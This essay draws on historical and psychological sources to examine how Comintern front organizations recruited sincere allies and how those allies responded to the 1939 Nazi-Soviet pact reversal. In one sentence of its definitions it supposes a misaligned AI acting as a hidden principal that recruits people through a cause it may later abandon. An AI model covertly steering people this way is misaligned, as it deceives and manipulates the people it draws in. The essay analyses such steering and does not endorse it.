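# Sincere allies and covert reversals: why committed supporters persuade well and may defect

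## The Popular Front, its allies and the reversal of August 1939

The Communist International, or Comintern, which directed Communist parties from Moscow, adopted the Popular Front policy at a congress in the summer of 1935. Until 1939, the parties made alliances with socialists, liberals and anyone else willing to oppose fascism. The policy gave many of the parties a place in political life that they had never had before, largely through non-Communists who wanted Hitler stopped. On 23 August 1939 the Soviet Union signed a nonaggression pact with Nazi Germany, and within weeks the Comintern was telling its parties that fascism had become a secondary matter.

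The Hollywood Anti-Nazi League shows what this meant for one kind of supporter. *Hollywood Fights Back*, a history from the library of California State University, Northridge, says a small group of celebrities, including the writers Dorothy Parker and Donald Ogden Stewart, founded the league in July 1936. The Norman Lear Center dates the founding to April and describes a wider movement of Hollywood liberals, Communists and even some Republicans. A writer who joined that year would have learned in August 1939 that the Soviet government had signed a pact with Nazi Germany. The Communists among the league's organizers took their politics from the Soviet government. The league stopped campaigning against the Nazis and, before the year was out, renamed itself the Hollywood League for Democratic Action. The writer could drift away, denounce her former colleagues, or find a reason to stay. Her choice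 would depend a good deal on why she had joined.

A *hidden principal* is a party that directs a campaign or organization without saying so, here the Soviet leadership. The *cover cause* is the public aim through which it recruits, here opposition to fascism, and it can be a good cause. A *front organization* presents itself as independent while a hidden principal steers it. *The line* is the position that a party requires its members and fronts to defend at a given time, and a *reversal* is a change of the line that contradicts the cover cause. A reversal differs from exposure, in which supporters find out who was behind the work but the work itself has not changed. The principal need not be a government. A misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, would also fit these definitions if it recruited people through a cause it might later abandon.

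### Why the parties obeyed

The Bolsheviks founded the Comintern in 1919, expecting revolution to spread beyond Russia, but it did not. In *The Communist International*, her edition of the organization's documents, Degras (1965) traces Moscow's authority to that failure. Only the Russians had won, so the other leaders took their advice, and parties that could not make a revolution could still draw legitimacy from the Russian one. Leaders who disputed their instructions resigned or faced expulsion, and none built a rival party that lasted. Moscow's material help was part of the reason, but Degras gives more weight to the rank and file, whose attachment was emotional and uncritical and who would not leave with a dissident.

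The American Communist Party is a good illustration because money and force mattered so little in it. According to a 1982 review essay in The New York Review of Books, Stalin publicly removed the party's leader, Jay Lovestone, in 1929, only weeks after a party convention had overwhelmingly endorsed him. The essay attributes the members' deference to their belief that Marxism-Leninism was a science. They deferred to the only party that had taken and kept power, much as a beginner in physics would defer to Einstein. After Washington recognized the Soviet Union in 1933, Moscow sent its instructions more discreetly. By 1939 Earl Browder, then the party's leader, was receiving them by shortwave radio.

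The Comintern was not simply a branch of the Soviet foreign ministry, as Degras points out. From 1928 it imposed "class against class", a policy under which Communists treated socialists as enemies. This isolated the Communist parties, proved fatal in Germany, and arguably hurt the Soviet Union too. The Popular Front, by contrast, closely suited Soviet interests, because Moscow wanted allies against Germany.

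Anti-fascism was a rather unusual cover cause, because the Soviet leadership did want Hitler contained in 1936. A supporter who believed this was right, though she may have wrongly assumed that the commitment was unconditional.

The coalition was very wide. Among those it welcomed, Degras lists "progressive churchmen", "honest conservatives" and the reformist socialists whom Communists had recently called traitors. It excluded only "renegades", the people who had broken with Communism. She explains that heretics remain dangerous, while the heathen can be converted. The Comintern was therefore treating former insiders as a special kind of enemy long before the pact.

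### How a front was built and steered

A hidden principal can found a new front or move into an existing organization, as Communists did with the Washington Commonwealth Federation. Cuthill, in *Building the People's Republic in Washington State*, describes how left-wing Democrats, labor activists and technocrats (who wanted experts to plan production) set up the federation in October 1935 to win elections and pass welfare laws. At first its rules barred openly Communist organizations, but Communists joined as individuals because they saw it as a way to advance the anti-fascist policy that the Comintern had just adopted.

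The Communists gained posts from which a few people could guide a large organization, though they never became the majority. Howard Costigan, a founder of the federation and its executive secretary, joined the Communist Party in April 1936. That same month Eugene Dennett, a party organizer, became chairman of the resolutions committee, through which the federation's positions on foreign affairs passed. Hugh DeLacy, who also became a Communist, was later president. The federation set up a committee for the Spanish Republic and sent $500 to the national relief campaign. In 1938 it called for a boycott of Japanese goods, and it used leaflets to tell shoppers to ask the salesgirl for non-fascist products.

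An ordinary member had little reason to object to any of this. The federation got labor laws passed, and Cuthill credits the Communists in it with doing real good for the state's poor. This kind of steering is very hard to notice while the members and the principal share the same aims, as they did for about three years.

The *fellow travelers* around such bodies supported the party's politics and worked with it without being members. The term translates a Russian word that Leon Trotsky popularized in 1923 for writers who accepted the revolution without being revolutionaries. Trotsky thought the question about a fellow traveler was always how far he would go, and that the answer depended less on his character than on the course of events.

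### The line from 1935 to 1941

The best witness to the changes in the Comintern's line is its head, Georgi Dimitrov, a Bulgarian already famous for defying his Nazi prosecutors at the Reichstag fire trial. He recorded the changes almost day by day in *The Diary of Georgi Dimitrov, 1933-1949*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1935 | The Comintern's seventh congress adopts the Popular Front against fascism |
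| 23 August 1939 | The Soviet Union and Germany sign the nonaggression pact |
| 8 September 1939 | A Comintern directive calls the war "imperialist" and tells parties not to support it |
| Late September 1939 | Coded messages declare the Popular Front obsolete and fascism secondary |
| 22 June 1941 | Germany invades the Soviet Union, and the Comintern returns to anti-fascism |

The reversal came about two weeks after the pact, and the interval shows how little anyone below Stalin knew. According to Law & Liberty's *Whiplash*, an essay on the Comintern's ciphered cables, the Comintern assured the parties on 22 August that the talks with Germany were a way to push Britain and France into an agreement, and urged them to fight German fascism even harder. (The published diary dates a meeting about a directive on the German talks to 8 August, which would mean two weeks' notice, but that date fits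 badly with everything else and is probably an error.) On 27 August the Comintern's leaders asked Stalin what the French Communists should do, and he did not reply at once.

On 1 September, with German troops in Poland, Dimitrov cabled the French party that it should not give its government unqualified support, because that government had strengthened Germany by betraying Czechoslovakia and Spain. His reasoning was still anti-fascist. In the same telegram he asked the French to tell Harry Pollitt, the British party's leader, that the British position was correct and that he should keep to it.

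Six days later Stalin called Dimitrov to the Kremlin. He said the war was between two groups of capitalist countries, and he saw nothing wrong in their "having a good hard fight" or in Germany shaking England's position. He also said that setting democracy against fascism had been entirely correct before the war but was now incorrect. The slogan of the Popular Front was dropped. The directive of 8 September listed the British party among those that "must immediately correct their political line", one week after its leader, Pollitt, had received Moscow's approval. Pollitt resisted and lost his post. Law & Liberty dates the Kremlin meeting to 9 September, but the Presidential Library, a Russian state archive, lists minutes of a Comintern secretariat meeting on the war for that day, which probably explains the difference.

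Even then the new line took weeks to settle. On 14 September the Comintern sent the Czechoslovak party a cable that refused any help to the exiled president Edvard Beneš and his Western backers but still promised that Czech, German and Austrian workers would overthrow Hitler (Stalin Digital Archive, *Secret Cables of the Comintern, 1933–1943*). Dimitrov and two colleagues spent more than a week drafting theses on the war. While they worked, Stalin's lieutenant Andrei Zhdanov telephoned to say that Stalin would have written a whole book by now. A firmer cable to the French party on 28 September, also in the archive, called the war reactionary on the part of both France and Germany and ruled out national defense as a position for French Communists.

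The Washington federation learned that guessing was risky. On 16 September its board declared that America must stop aiding Germany against Poland. The Red Army entered Poland the next day. Costigan, who also did not know about the division of Poland, could only suggest that the Soviet Union must be guarding its own border against the German advance.

The most revealing documents are two coded messages to the American party, printed in full in *Two Soviet messages to the CPUSA in 1939* (Jaffe, 1975). The second, from early October, closely repeats Stalin's private reasoning that Hitler, "without knowing it", was helping to shatter the bourgeoisie. It also tells Communists to keep "the mass anti-fascist sentiment built up by us" from helping the British and French governments, while giving no aid to Hitler. The Comintern now had to hold back the anti-fascist feeling that four years of sincere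 recruitment had produced. The message concedes that this would be neither simple nor easy and that some Communists might hesitate.

Members outside the leadership received the public version of the new line. The October 1939 issue of The Communist International (1939), the Comintern's monthly, carried articles titled "The Bankruptcy of Imperialist Poland" and "The Second Imperialist War and the Youth". One title still called for a fight against the war criminals in Berlin as well as in London and Paris.

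The turn back in 1941 was about as abrupt, although the Comintern had begun that spring to support Yugoslav and Greek resistance to Germany. On 21 June Dimitrov asked the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for instructions to the parties, and Molotov answered that the situation was unclear. Germany invaded the Soviet Union the next morning. Two days later Dimitrov rebuked the British Communists for describing the war as one between capitalism and socialism and for attacking Churchill, though such attacks had followed the party line a week earlier. Members who had stayed in the party and waited for it to return to anti-fascism had waited twenty-two months.

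### Kinds of ally

People who worked for the same front could differ in almost everything that would matter in August 1939. It helps to separate them into five kinds.

| Kind of ally | Knows who directs the work? | Why they help | What they are loyal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause-committed ally | Perhaps | Belief in the cover cause | The cover cause |
| Organization-committed member | Usually | Belief, trust, belonging | The party, its leaders or its community |
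| Paid collaborator | Perhaps | Mainly money or another private reward | Often neither |
| Cynical collaborator | Knows at least that the cause is a pretext | Private advantage | Neither |
| Unwitting ally | No | Any motive | Often the cover cause |

The kinds overlap because "unwitting" describes what a person knows, "paid" describes a motive, and "cause-committed" describes what the person is loyal to. A Hollywood donor who had never heard of the Comintern was both unwitting and cause-committed. A typist on a front's payroll might be unwitting and paid. A liberal could be fully informed and still sincere if he knew that Communists ran the committee and decided that they were doing the most against Hitler.

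Knowledge also comes in degrees. Dimitrov ran the organization that issued the line, but he had to wait for Stalin to tell him what the pact meant for it. People can also be loyal to more than one thing. Pollitt, a veteran party man, balked at the new line, so he plainly cared about the cause as well as the party. Before September 1939, nothing had forced him to decide which mattered more.

### The claim and how to test it

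The claim is that sincere allies persuade better than people who make the same case without believing it, but are also more likely to make a *public break* when the line reverses, meaning that they leave and openly oppose their former side. If both parts are true, a hidden principal faces a tradeoff, because the recruits who help it most before a reversal can also harm it most afterwards.

The word "sincere" is ambiguous because it fits two kinds of ally equally well. The cause-committed ally lost the cause she had joined for in September 1939. The organization-committed member lost much less, since his party, his comrades and the Soviet Union were all still there. Degras cites the 1939 reversal as the most striking proof that Moscow's authority sufficed, and most Communists continued to follow it. If devotion to the party keeps people in while devotion to the cause drives them out, the strength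 of a person's belief predicts little until one knows what the belief was about. A fair test would therefore compare strong and weak believers in the same thing. It would also count quiet departures separately, because when someone merely stops paying dues, the principal loses a supporter but its opponents don't gain a witness.

The evidence makes that second count difficult. Party records for the 1930s are thin, and historians of the American party have always relied on interviews and autobiographies, according to the New York Review of Books essay. It adds that many early accounts by defectors were so hostile as to be barely credible. People who broke with the party publicly were more likely to write books than those who drifted away, so the famous cases tend to exaggerate how often disillusioned believers turned on their old side.

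## Why sincere advocates persuade better than hired ones

A listener can explain a speech in several ways. The speaker may have noticed something true, but he may also want the fee or the crowd's approval, or he may have spent his life among people who all think as he does. In 1972 the psychologist Harold Kelley proposed two rules for how people weigh such explanations. *Discounting* means that listeners treat a speech as weaker evidence for its claim when they can see another reason for the speaker to make it. *Augmentation* means that they treat it as stronger evidence when the speaker had reasons to say the opposite, because the truth of the claim is then the most likely reason he spoke.

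Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. A hired speaker would make the claim either way, so hearing it from him doesn't change the odds. A speaker whose interests run against the claim might, to use invented figures, make it 30 percent of the time if it were true and 5 percent of the time if it were false. Hearing it from her moves the odds to six to one. A sensible listener should care about the ratio between those two percentages. Even a perfectly honest speaker's claim can be weak evidence if she would have reached the same conclusion whatever the facts were.

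### How listeners judge motives

*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) that separates honesty from bias. Participants read about a town in the West whose main industry was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river permanently. The researchers worded the description so that readers would start out neutral. Participants then saw part of a campaign speech in which a lawyer running for mayor took the environmental side. Some learned that he used to work with environmental interests, others that he used to work with industry. The researchers also varied whether he was speaking to company workers or to a crowd of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

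An environmental past led readers to suspect what the researchers called a *knowledge bias*, meaning that the lawyer believed what he said but had a one-sided view of the facts. A friendly crowd led them to suspect a *reporting bias*, meaning that he was telling people what they wanted to hear. Either suspicion made the speech less persuasive than it was when his past or his audience suggested he would take the opposite side. But only the friendly crowd made him look insincere, and readers thought that the lawyer with the environmental past meant what he said.

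This complicates the idea that sincerity persuades. A known Communist who denounced Hitler in 1936 was usually sincere, but a skeptical listener could attribute the speech to his politics. The same speech was much harder to dismiss when a conservative clergyman gave it. A front most needed allies who believed in the cause but whom nobody expected to support it, which helps explain why the Comintern courted churchmen and conservatives.

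Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966) had already tested a starker case. They gave junior high school pupils arguments about the power of the courts and attributed them either to a criminal or to a prosecutor. When both argued that the courts should have more power, the criminal was more persuasive, although stronger courts were against his interest. In a second experiment the two did about equally well when each argued against his own interest, so low standing was no great handicap to a speaker with nothing to gain.

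The same thing happens in party politics. In 2011 the political scientist Adam Berinsky reported an experiment on a false rumor about the American health care law of 2010. Some participants read a correction from a Republican senator and others read one from a Democrat. The Republican's correction worked better, even among Democratic voters. A Democrat would defend the law in any case, so participants learned little from his denial.

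Wood lists about ten studies in which speakers who took an unexpected position came across as more honest and persuaded more people, but she also notes that these effects sometimes failed to appear. In one exception, from 1968, a speaker who said what everyone expected lost a little credibility but was still as persuasive as a speaker the audience knew nothing about. In a 1975 study, a hippie argued against marijuana and a seminarian argued for it. Listeners thought both were unusually sincere, but only the hippie changed more minds. Nearly all the participants in this research were students reading about matters that would never affect them. The experiments are good evidence that people reason about motives, but much weaker evidence of how much that reasoning affects votes or donations.

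Trust also changes how closely people read. Joseph Priester and Richard Petty (1995) gave students a case for compulsory final examinations and described its author as either very honest or very dishonest. Students who disliked effortful thinking checked the arguments less carefully when they trusted the author, and weak arguments then persuaded them about as well as strong ones. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking went by the quality of the arguments whether or not they trusted him. Less careful reading may help a hidden principal more than the ally's reputation does, because the principal often writes the material and the ally only signs it.

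However, the penalty for being distrusted seems to wear off. Hovland and Weiss (1951) compared credible and less credible sources and found that audiences discounted the less credible ones at first, but the discount faded with time. One explanation is that people remember a claim longer than they remember who made it. If so, a sincere ally is most valuable when people will decide soon, such as when a public meeting takes a collection, and less valuable in slowly shaping what a country takes for granted.

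### What belief does for the speaker

So far, only what listeners think the speaker believes has mattered. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argued that this is hard to separate from what the speaker actually believes. He proposed that people give themselves away when they say things they do not believe, so they come to deceive themselves in order to deceive others better.

Schwardmann and van der Weele's *Deception and self-deception* (2019) tested both halves of this idea with 288 people in a Munich laboratory. Everyone took a short intelligence test in an anonymous group of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers", played by the other participants, that they had done well. Before any interviews, everyone privately estimated the chance that they had finished in the top two of their group, and was paid for accuracy. Those who expected to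 persuade employers gave an average estimate of 62.0 percent, compared with 57.8 percent for the others. The difference loses statistical significance if one unusually pessimistic participant is left out, but a second experiment with 400 people found a somewhat larger gap, 60.8 percent against 54.4.

To test whether confidence makes people more persuasive, the researchers varied it at random. They showed each candidate a ball drawn from one of two urns. The ball was black with a probability of three in four if the candidate had finished in the top two, and one in four if not. Some candidates therefore got misleadingly good or bad news, which changed their confidence for reasons unrelated to ability or charm. Each candidate then told an employer face to face, in a single sentence, the chance that he or she was in the top two. Every extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employer's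 estimate by about a third of a point, though the plausible range runs from 0.07 to 0.57. Most of this effect remained when the researchers held constant the number the candidate stated, so employers were apparently picking up something in the face or voice.

This is the most direct evidence that private belief helps a speaker, but it concerns people's confidence in their own test scores, expressed in one sentence across a table. That is different from believing that fascism threatens Europe and giving a speech about it at a rally.

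Megan Smith, Robert Trivers and William von Hippel (2017) studied a case closer to advocacy by having people argue about someone else. They asked 306 online participants to write about a man called Mark after watching as many videos of him as they liked. Some had to make him likable, some had to make him unlikable, and the rest were free to report whatever they thought, with a bonus for being persuasive. Those who had to praise Mark stopped watching sooner if the early videos showed him behaving well. They ended up with a better opinion of him, and readers found their essays more convincing. The researchers did not assign that better opinion directly, so the evidence that it made the essays more convincing is weaker than in the Munich study.

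Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same sequence with written messages about performance in a test. People who expected to persuade others overestimated how well they had done, looked for feedback likely to flatter them, and became more persuasive as their confidence rose. But the shift in belief was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation among 600 online workers.

### When the hired speaker starts to believe

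If arguing for a position makes people believe it, a speaker who takes the job for the money may come to believe it within a month, and the gap between sincere and hired speakers should narrow on its own.

Competitive debating is a good test because organizers assign the sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, across 19 motions on subjects such as free movement in the European Union. Debaters had fifteen minutes to prepare after learning their side. Just before the debaters spoke, the researchers asked them how likely relevant facts were to be true, and paid them for accuracy. Those arguing for a motion were already about 7 percentage points more inclined than their opponents to believe the facts that supported it. They were also about 6 points more confident that their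 side would win in the other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the result.

The gap in factual beliefs was larger than the gap between debaters whose own politics favored a motion and those whose politics did not, which was less than 5 points. Hearing the other side for an hour did not reliably close the gap in factual beliefs. Raising the reward for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference either, and most of the effect on factual beliefs remained the next day. Experienced debaters' factual beliefs shifted only about half as much, but their confidence shifted just as much. The judges also gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their assigned side, which fits the laboratory work.

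These effects are modest, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation for both kinds of belief. Averaged across all their measures, Schwardmann and colleagues found an effect about a fifth as large as the one in earlier laboratory studies. They suspect that those studies used unusually divisive topics and that journals favored large results.

The new beliefs can also outlast the job. Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, assigned people to act as prosecutors or defense lawyers in a criminal case, then asked them to predict the ruling after they had left the role. Their predictions still leaned toward their old side, even when they were offered substantial payment for accuracy. Spamann (2024) warns against applying this too quickly to real lawyers, because the participants were lay people judging facts, while American law schools train students to see how often a legal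 question can go either way. Professional advocates may be better than amateurs at arguing a case without believing it.

A hired speaker can also persuade people without believing the message. Textbooks such as Lumen Learning's give paid expert witnesses and celebrity endorsers as standard examples of speakers whom audiences may discount. But Macmillan's psychology textbook describes the actor Dennis Haysbert, who is paid to appear in commercials for the insurer Allstate, as an effective spokesman. Viewers know he is selling insurance, but he persuades them because he seems likable and straightforward. Audiences also aren't very good at catching liars. Schwardmann and van der Weele note that people in laboratories detect lies only slightly better than chance, but suggest that spouses and professional recruiters may do better.

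Sincere speakers therefore have a smaller advantage than it first appears, at least in a single speech to strangers who do not know which speakers are paid. The advantage should grow when the audience can find out who is paying a speaker, or can watch how the speaker behaves over several years.

### Acts that cost something

In the debating study, the researchers also gave the debaters up to €10 to divide between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. Their assigned side had no clear effect on this choice before the debate. Afterwards it had a small effect, about a fifth of a step on a nine-step scale, even though the money was not their own. Fifteen minutes of preparation can change what people think is true, but these results don't suggest that it would make them give anything up.

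Sacrifice matters to audiences because people can easily profess beliefs they do not hold. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2009), in *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation and religion*, argued that people who learn from others need to protect themselves against being misled, and that they do so by attending to *credibility-enhancing displays*, acts that would be a sacrifice for someone who did not believe what he was saying. If a man says that a mushroom is safe and then eats it, he has given good evidence of his belief. He loses little by eating it if he is right, but it would be very foolish if he thought the mushroom was poisonous. Henrich's mathematical model shows how this habit of learning can sustain demanding practices together with the beliefs behind them, since each generation sees its elders make sacrifices for what they profess. He applies the idea to martyrdom and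 to rituals that involve pain or expense.

Paying advocates weakens the evidence that they believe in the cause. A volunteer who gives up her evenings to collect money for Spain shows that she cares about Spain, whereas an organizer who does the same work for a salary may simply need the money. A front could pay someone to speak, but a paid speaker wouldn't make the same impression as a well-known writer who risked her studio contract to speak for free.

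A costly act shows that the speaker holds a belief, but not that the belief is correct. Nor does it show whether he is loyal to the cause or to the party, since a militant who went to prison in 1936 might have done so for either.

An unwitting ally also has an advantage under questioning. Someone who knows that Moscow directs a committee must deny it, remember what he has said, and hope that no letter or former colleague contradicts him. An unwitting chairwoman can say truthfully that she joined to help refugees and that nobody gives her orders. She has no secret for her face to give away, and if documents later prove her wrong, she will look naive rather than dishonest. An unwitting clerk on a salary has the same advantage.

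In exchange, the principal loses some control. An advocate who doesn't know there is a secret doesn't know what to keep quiet about. She may offer to show a reporter the accounts, or invite a hostile socialist onto the board because he seems well qualified.

### Münzenberg's committees

Willi Münzenberg, a German Communist and publisher, made a method of recruiting sincere advocates. In 1921, during the Volga famine, he set up an organization in Berlin, later known as Workers' International Relief, to collect aid for Soviet Russia. The artist Käthe Kollwitz, who was never a Communist Party member, drew a poster for it, and Albert Einstein and George Bernard Shaw were among those who lent their names. Famine relief was a clever choice of cause because people could support it without having any opinion of Lenin.

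Münzenberg's later campaigns followed much the same pattern. He picked an aim that many people already shared, found well-known sponsors, and left the daily work to a secretariat in which Communists held the important posts. The League against Imperialism, which opened with a congress in Brussels in 1927, had Einstein as an honorary president and Jawaharlal Nehru among its delegates. In 1932 the French writers Henri Barbusse and Romain Rolland issued the call for an antiwar congress in Amsterdam. Only Barbusse was a party member, so together they could appeal to both Communists and people who would have ignored an invitation from the party.

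The campaign over the Reichstag fire of February 1933 shows most clearly what outsiders could add. The Nazis blamed the Communists for burning the German parliament, and tried Dimitrov and three other Communists alongside Marinus van der Lubbe, a Dutchman whom the police had caught in the building. Listeners could discount a Communist's denial because he was speaking for the accused. Münzenberg, by then an exile in Paris, worked through a relief committee for the victims of German fascism, chaired by the British Labour peer Lord Marley. His staff produced *The Brown Book of the Hitler Terror*, which blamed the Nazis for the fire, and Marley wrote the introduction. In September a panel of lawyers from several countries held a public inquiry in London. Its chairman, D. N. Pritt, was sympathetic to the Soviet Union, but he was also a senior English barrister, and the American member, Arthur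 Garfield Hays, was a well-known defender of civil liberties. Just before the trial opened in Leipzig, the panel published findings that cleared the Communists and cast suspicion on the Nazis.

None of these people had to pretend. Nazi violence was real, and the Leipzig court itself acquitted the four Communists that December. But the *Brown Book* mixed well-founded reports of terror with invented material about the fire, which many historians now think van der Lubbe set alone, though this is still disputed. The sponsors could not easily tell the good evidence from the bad. Einstein, whose name appeared on the book as president of the committee, had to explain that he had not written it. This seems similar to what Priester and Petty found in their students. Readers who trust a sponsor's name will accept weak claims along with strong ones, and the sponsor may not know which are which.

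Two histories of Münzenberg differ more over how much he achieved than over what he tried to do. Stephen Koch, in *Double Lives* (1994), presents him as the hidden organizer behind a large part of the intellectual left between the wars. Critics have called this account conspiratorial and thinly supported. Sean McMeekin, in *The Red Millionaire* (2003), draws on the Moscow archives to portray a far less impressive figure, who ran through Comintern subsidies and lost money on his businesses. McMeekin also describes Münzenberg's famine relief as small beside the American effort under Herbert Hoover.

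The numbers that fronts published do little to settle this. Arthur Koestler, who worked for Münzenberg in Paris, later put the circulation of the *Brown Book* in the millions. The Amsterdam congress drew more than two thousand delegates. An organizer who depended on money from Moscow had reason to report large figures, and a front could inflate its membership by counting every member of an affiliated trade union. Even an accurate count would include many people who already agreed before they read the book or attended the congress.

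A historian measuring persuasion would need to know what people thought before and after a campaign, or to compare towns it reached with similar towns it did not. No one collected such evidence in 1933, when opinion polling had barely begun. Hitler was also giving people new reasons to oppose him every month. Some people at Münzenberg's meetings had surely learned something from his sponsors, but many would have turned against the Nazis without his meetings.

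## Who left and who stayed after the Nazi-Soviet Pact

The American Communist Party had 66,000 registered members in 1939, according to Gregory and Flores, who compiled its internal records. Membership fell while the pact was in force and rose again after 1941, when the United States and the Soviet Union became allies. The figures for 1940 and 1941 are less certain than the one for 1939, but the party probably shrank by between a sixth and a third. Even if it shrank by a third, it was still two thirds of its 1939 size after nearly two years of a party line that contradicted most of what it had taught since 1935.

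Few of these people were long-standing members. The party had fewer than 20,000 members until 1933, so at least 46,000 of those on the register in 1939 had joined since then, mostly while it was campaigning against Hitler. If anti-fascism had been their only reason for staying, the party should have lost most of them. A fall of a third would be 22,000 people, which is less than half of the newcomers. More than that must have left, because new recruits would have replaced some of them, but a party that had just made itself so unpopular can't have recruited very many. Many people who joined to oppose fascism seem to have grown attached to the party itself, or to have accepted its leaders' explanation that the new line served the same ends.

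The register was also slow to show that people had left. Party officials thought registered membership exceeded dues collections by 10 to 20 percent, so perhaps 55,000 to 60,000 of the 66,000 registered members were paying. A member who quit in September 1939 could stop paying dues and stay on the register until the next registration.

The British party had grown in much the same way, from 6,500 members in February 1935 to 17,750 in July 1939, according to *The Zig-Zag Left*, a chapter in a history of the party. *Their finest hour* (Parker, 2010) gives a higher figure of 22,738 for December 1941, but by then the party had been supporting the war again for six months. A year later it claimed 56,000 members, many of whom had done little more than sign a form. Parker quotes Harry McShane, a Glasgow Communist, who remembered hundreds of people joining at mass meetings that called for an Allied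 landing in Europe. Only about a third of them ever came to a branch. These totals can't show how many people left in 1939 and 1940, but they do show how fast the party could recruit once its line matched a popular cause again.

### Pollitt and the British leadership

Two meetings of the British party's Central Committee come closer to an experiment, because the same people considered the same question eight days apart. *Anti-fascist or Imperialist War* (Phillips, 2015) describes both. On 2 September the party had issued a manifesto that supported the war against Hitler and called for a new government to replace Neville Chamberlain's. On 24 September most of the committee reaffirmed it, with only Rajani Palme Dutt and William Rust opposed. The next day Dave Springhall, the party's representative at the Comintern, returned from Moscow with instructions to oppose the war. On 2 October, thirteen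 leaders who had gone along with the manifesto voted against it. Only three still supported it: Harry Pollitt; John Ross Campbell, who edited the Daily Worker; and William Gallacher, the party's one member of Parliament.

The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet and German governments jointly called for peace between the two meetings, which gave the committee something new to consider. Historians also disagree about whether the thirteen merely obeyed or came to agree, and Phillips finds some of both.

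Pollitt had published a pamphlet called *How to Win the War*, and he lost the party leadership because he sincerely supported the war. Campbell lost his post too. But Pollitt stayed in the party, publicly accepted the new line that autumn, and got his old job back after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. His case counts against the expectation that the most ardent anti-fascists were the first to leave.

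Ordinary members also accepted the change. After the party published its new manifesto on 7 October, it called meetings of its district committees and wider membership, and according to Phillips every meeting supported the new position. This unanimity is weak evidence of wider support, because people who had already given up on the party were unlikely to attend.

It does, however, fit what Communists in Philadelphia later told an interviewer. *Problems and Crises, 1939–1956*, a chapter based on those interviews, describes most members staying while many intellectuals left. Meyer Weiner could remember only a few organizers who quit over the pact. Stan Wax was dismayed to find himself on the same side as Burton K. Wheeler, a senator who wanted to keep America out of the war, but he stayed, and so did all his friends, as far as he could tell. The sample is clearly biased, because the interviews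 were mostly with people who had stayed, and anyone who drifted away in 1939 was much less likely to be included.

Conditions in Europe were harsher, but Law & Liberty describes a similar outcome there, with some Communists quitting in the autumn of 1939 and most still looking to Moscow for guidance. Still, the party in occupied Czechoslovakia reported that the Soviet position had left many workers "disoriented".

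### The Left Book Club

The best figures for sympathizers come from the Left Book Club, which the London publisher Victor Gollancz started in 1936 with the writer John Strachey and Harold Laski, a lecturer at the London School of Economics. *Orwell's battle with the intelligentsia* (Clarke, 2015) gives its two main aims as making the case for socialism and uniting as many people as possible against fascism. For a small subscription, members received a book every month and could join a local group to discuss it. *Balancing politics and publishing* (Roscoe, 2019) describes the club's summer schools, holidays and cinema trips. Some factory workers set up lending libraries of its books. By April 1939 the club had 57,000 members and 1,200 local groups. The Right Book Club, which conservatives started in response, reached about 25,000 members.

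Accounts differ on whether the club was a front. According to *The Zig-Zag Left*, Communists wrote about a third of its books, held all its full-time jobs and dominated its local groups. Gollancz turned down George Orwell's *Homage to Catalonia*, which attacked the Communists' conduct in Spain, and the club's leaflets carried articles justifying the Soviet purges. But Gollancz was quick to threaten legal action when anyone linked him too closely with the Communist Party, and Roscoe thinks the club had a broader educational purpose than its critics allowed. Many members also belonged to the Labour Party, which threatened to expel them for being in the club. *The Zig-Zag Left* says Gollancz left "the party" when war came, but Clarke describes him as a Labour supporter, which fits the rest of his behavior better. Most members were probably cause-committed allies who thought well of the Soviet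 Union because it seemed to be standing up to Hitler.

By mid-1940 the club had only about 25,000 members left, according to *A Popular Vision*, a history of the arts and the left in New Zealand that covers the club in both countries. The club had lost 56 percent of its members in a little over a year and stopped organizing discussion groups. After the war it never rose much above 15,000 members, and it closed in 1948.

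This is a much steeper fall than the American party suffered, but nobody asked the 32,000 people who left the club why they did, and they had not necessarily turned against the Communists. The men who chose the club's books disagreed about basic principles for the first time that autumn, and the selections for November and December 1939 took contrasting views of the Soviet Union. By May 1940 Gollancz was attacking the Communist Party in print. A member who canceled that spring might have been an anti-fascist who felt cheated by the Communists or a Communist furious with Gollancz. Clarke thinks the club suffered for its new honesty because many of its readers had by then accepted the party's view of the war.

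They may also have had more ordinary reasons, since men were joining the army and families were moving. New Zealand offers a rough check on how much the war itself mattered. The association of club groups there was only four or five months old when the war began. Its national committee mostly supported the war, its president reported in April 1940 that differences of opinion had not disrupted the groups, and it escaped some of the wartime restrictions that hampered the club in Britain. But the association still faded. *A Popular Vision* finds no trace of it functioning far beyond its 1940 conference, and by 1941 an Auckland bookshop was selling club titles cheaply because members had resigned without notice.

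So a branch whose leaders never gave up the anti-fascist line also fell apart. The association was fragile because it was only a few months old, and confusion in London probably weakened it further, but its failure suggests that part of the British loss would have happened even without a reversal.

### The pact and the war

In Britain, the Communist Party's new manifesto came more than six weeks after the pact. For most of that time the party defended the pact and supported the war, so a sympathizer could accept Soviet diplomacy without giving up anti-fascism. In History Today's *The End of British Communism*, Oscar Clarke argues that most sympathizers did accept it and broke with the party later, over its opposition to the war.

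Supporters excused the pact in different ways. Strachey called it defensive. Kingsley Martin, editor of the New Statesman, blamed Chamberlain for being too hostile to Moscow to reach an agreement. Tribune, a left-wing weekly, presented the pact as a move for peace. Intellectuals friendly to the Soviet Union later justified its occupation of eastern Poland and its invasion of Finland.

They could not tolerate the Daily Worker. In February 1940 it ran an article agreeing with Hitler that Britain and Poland had forced the war on Germany, and it later blamed British aggression for the German invasion of Norway. Gollancz wrote in May that he had read the paper with "a sense of almost intolerable shame". In early 1941 he, Strachey and Laski joined Orwell in writing *The Betrayal of the Left*, a book of essays attacking Communist policy. All of them except Orwell took care to interpret Stalin's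 conduct charitably.

Clarke finds the same distinction in Heinrich Mann, a German novelist living in exile in France. Mann could credit Stalin with wisdom for keeping out of the war, but he could not forgive the French Communists for spreading defeatist propaganda in the factories of the country that had sheltered him.

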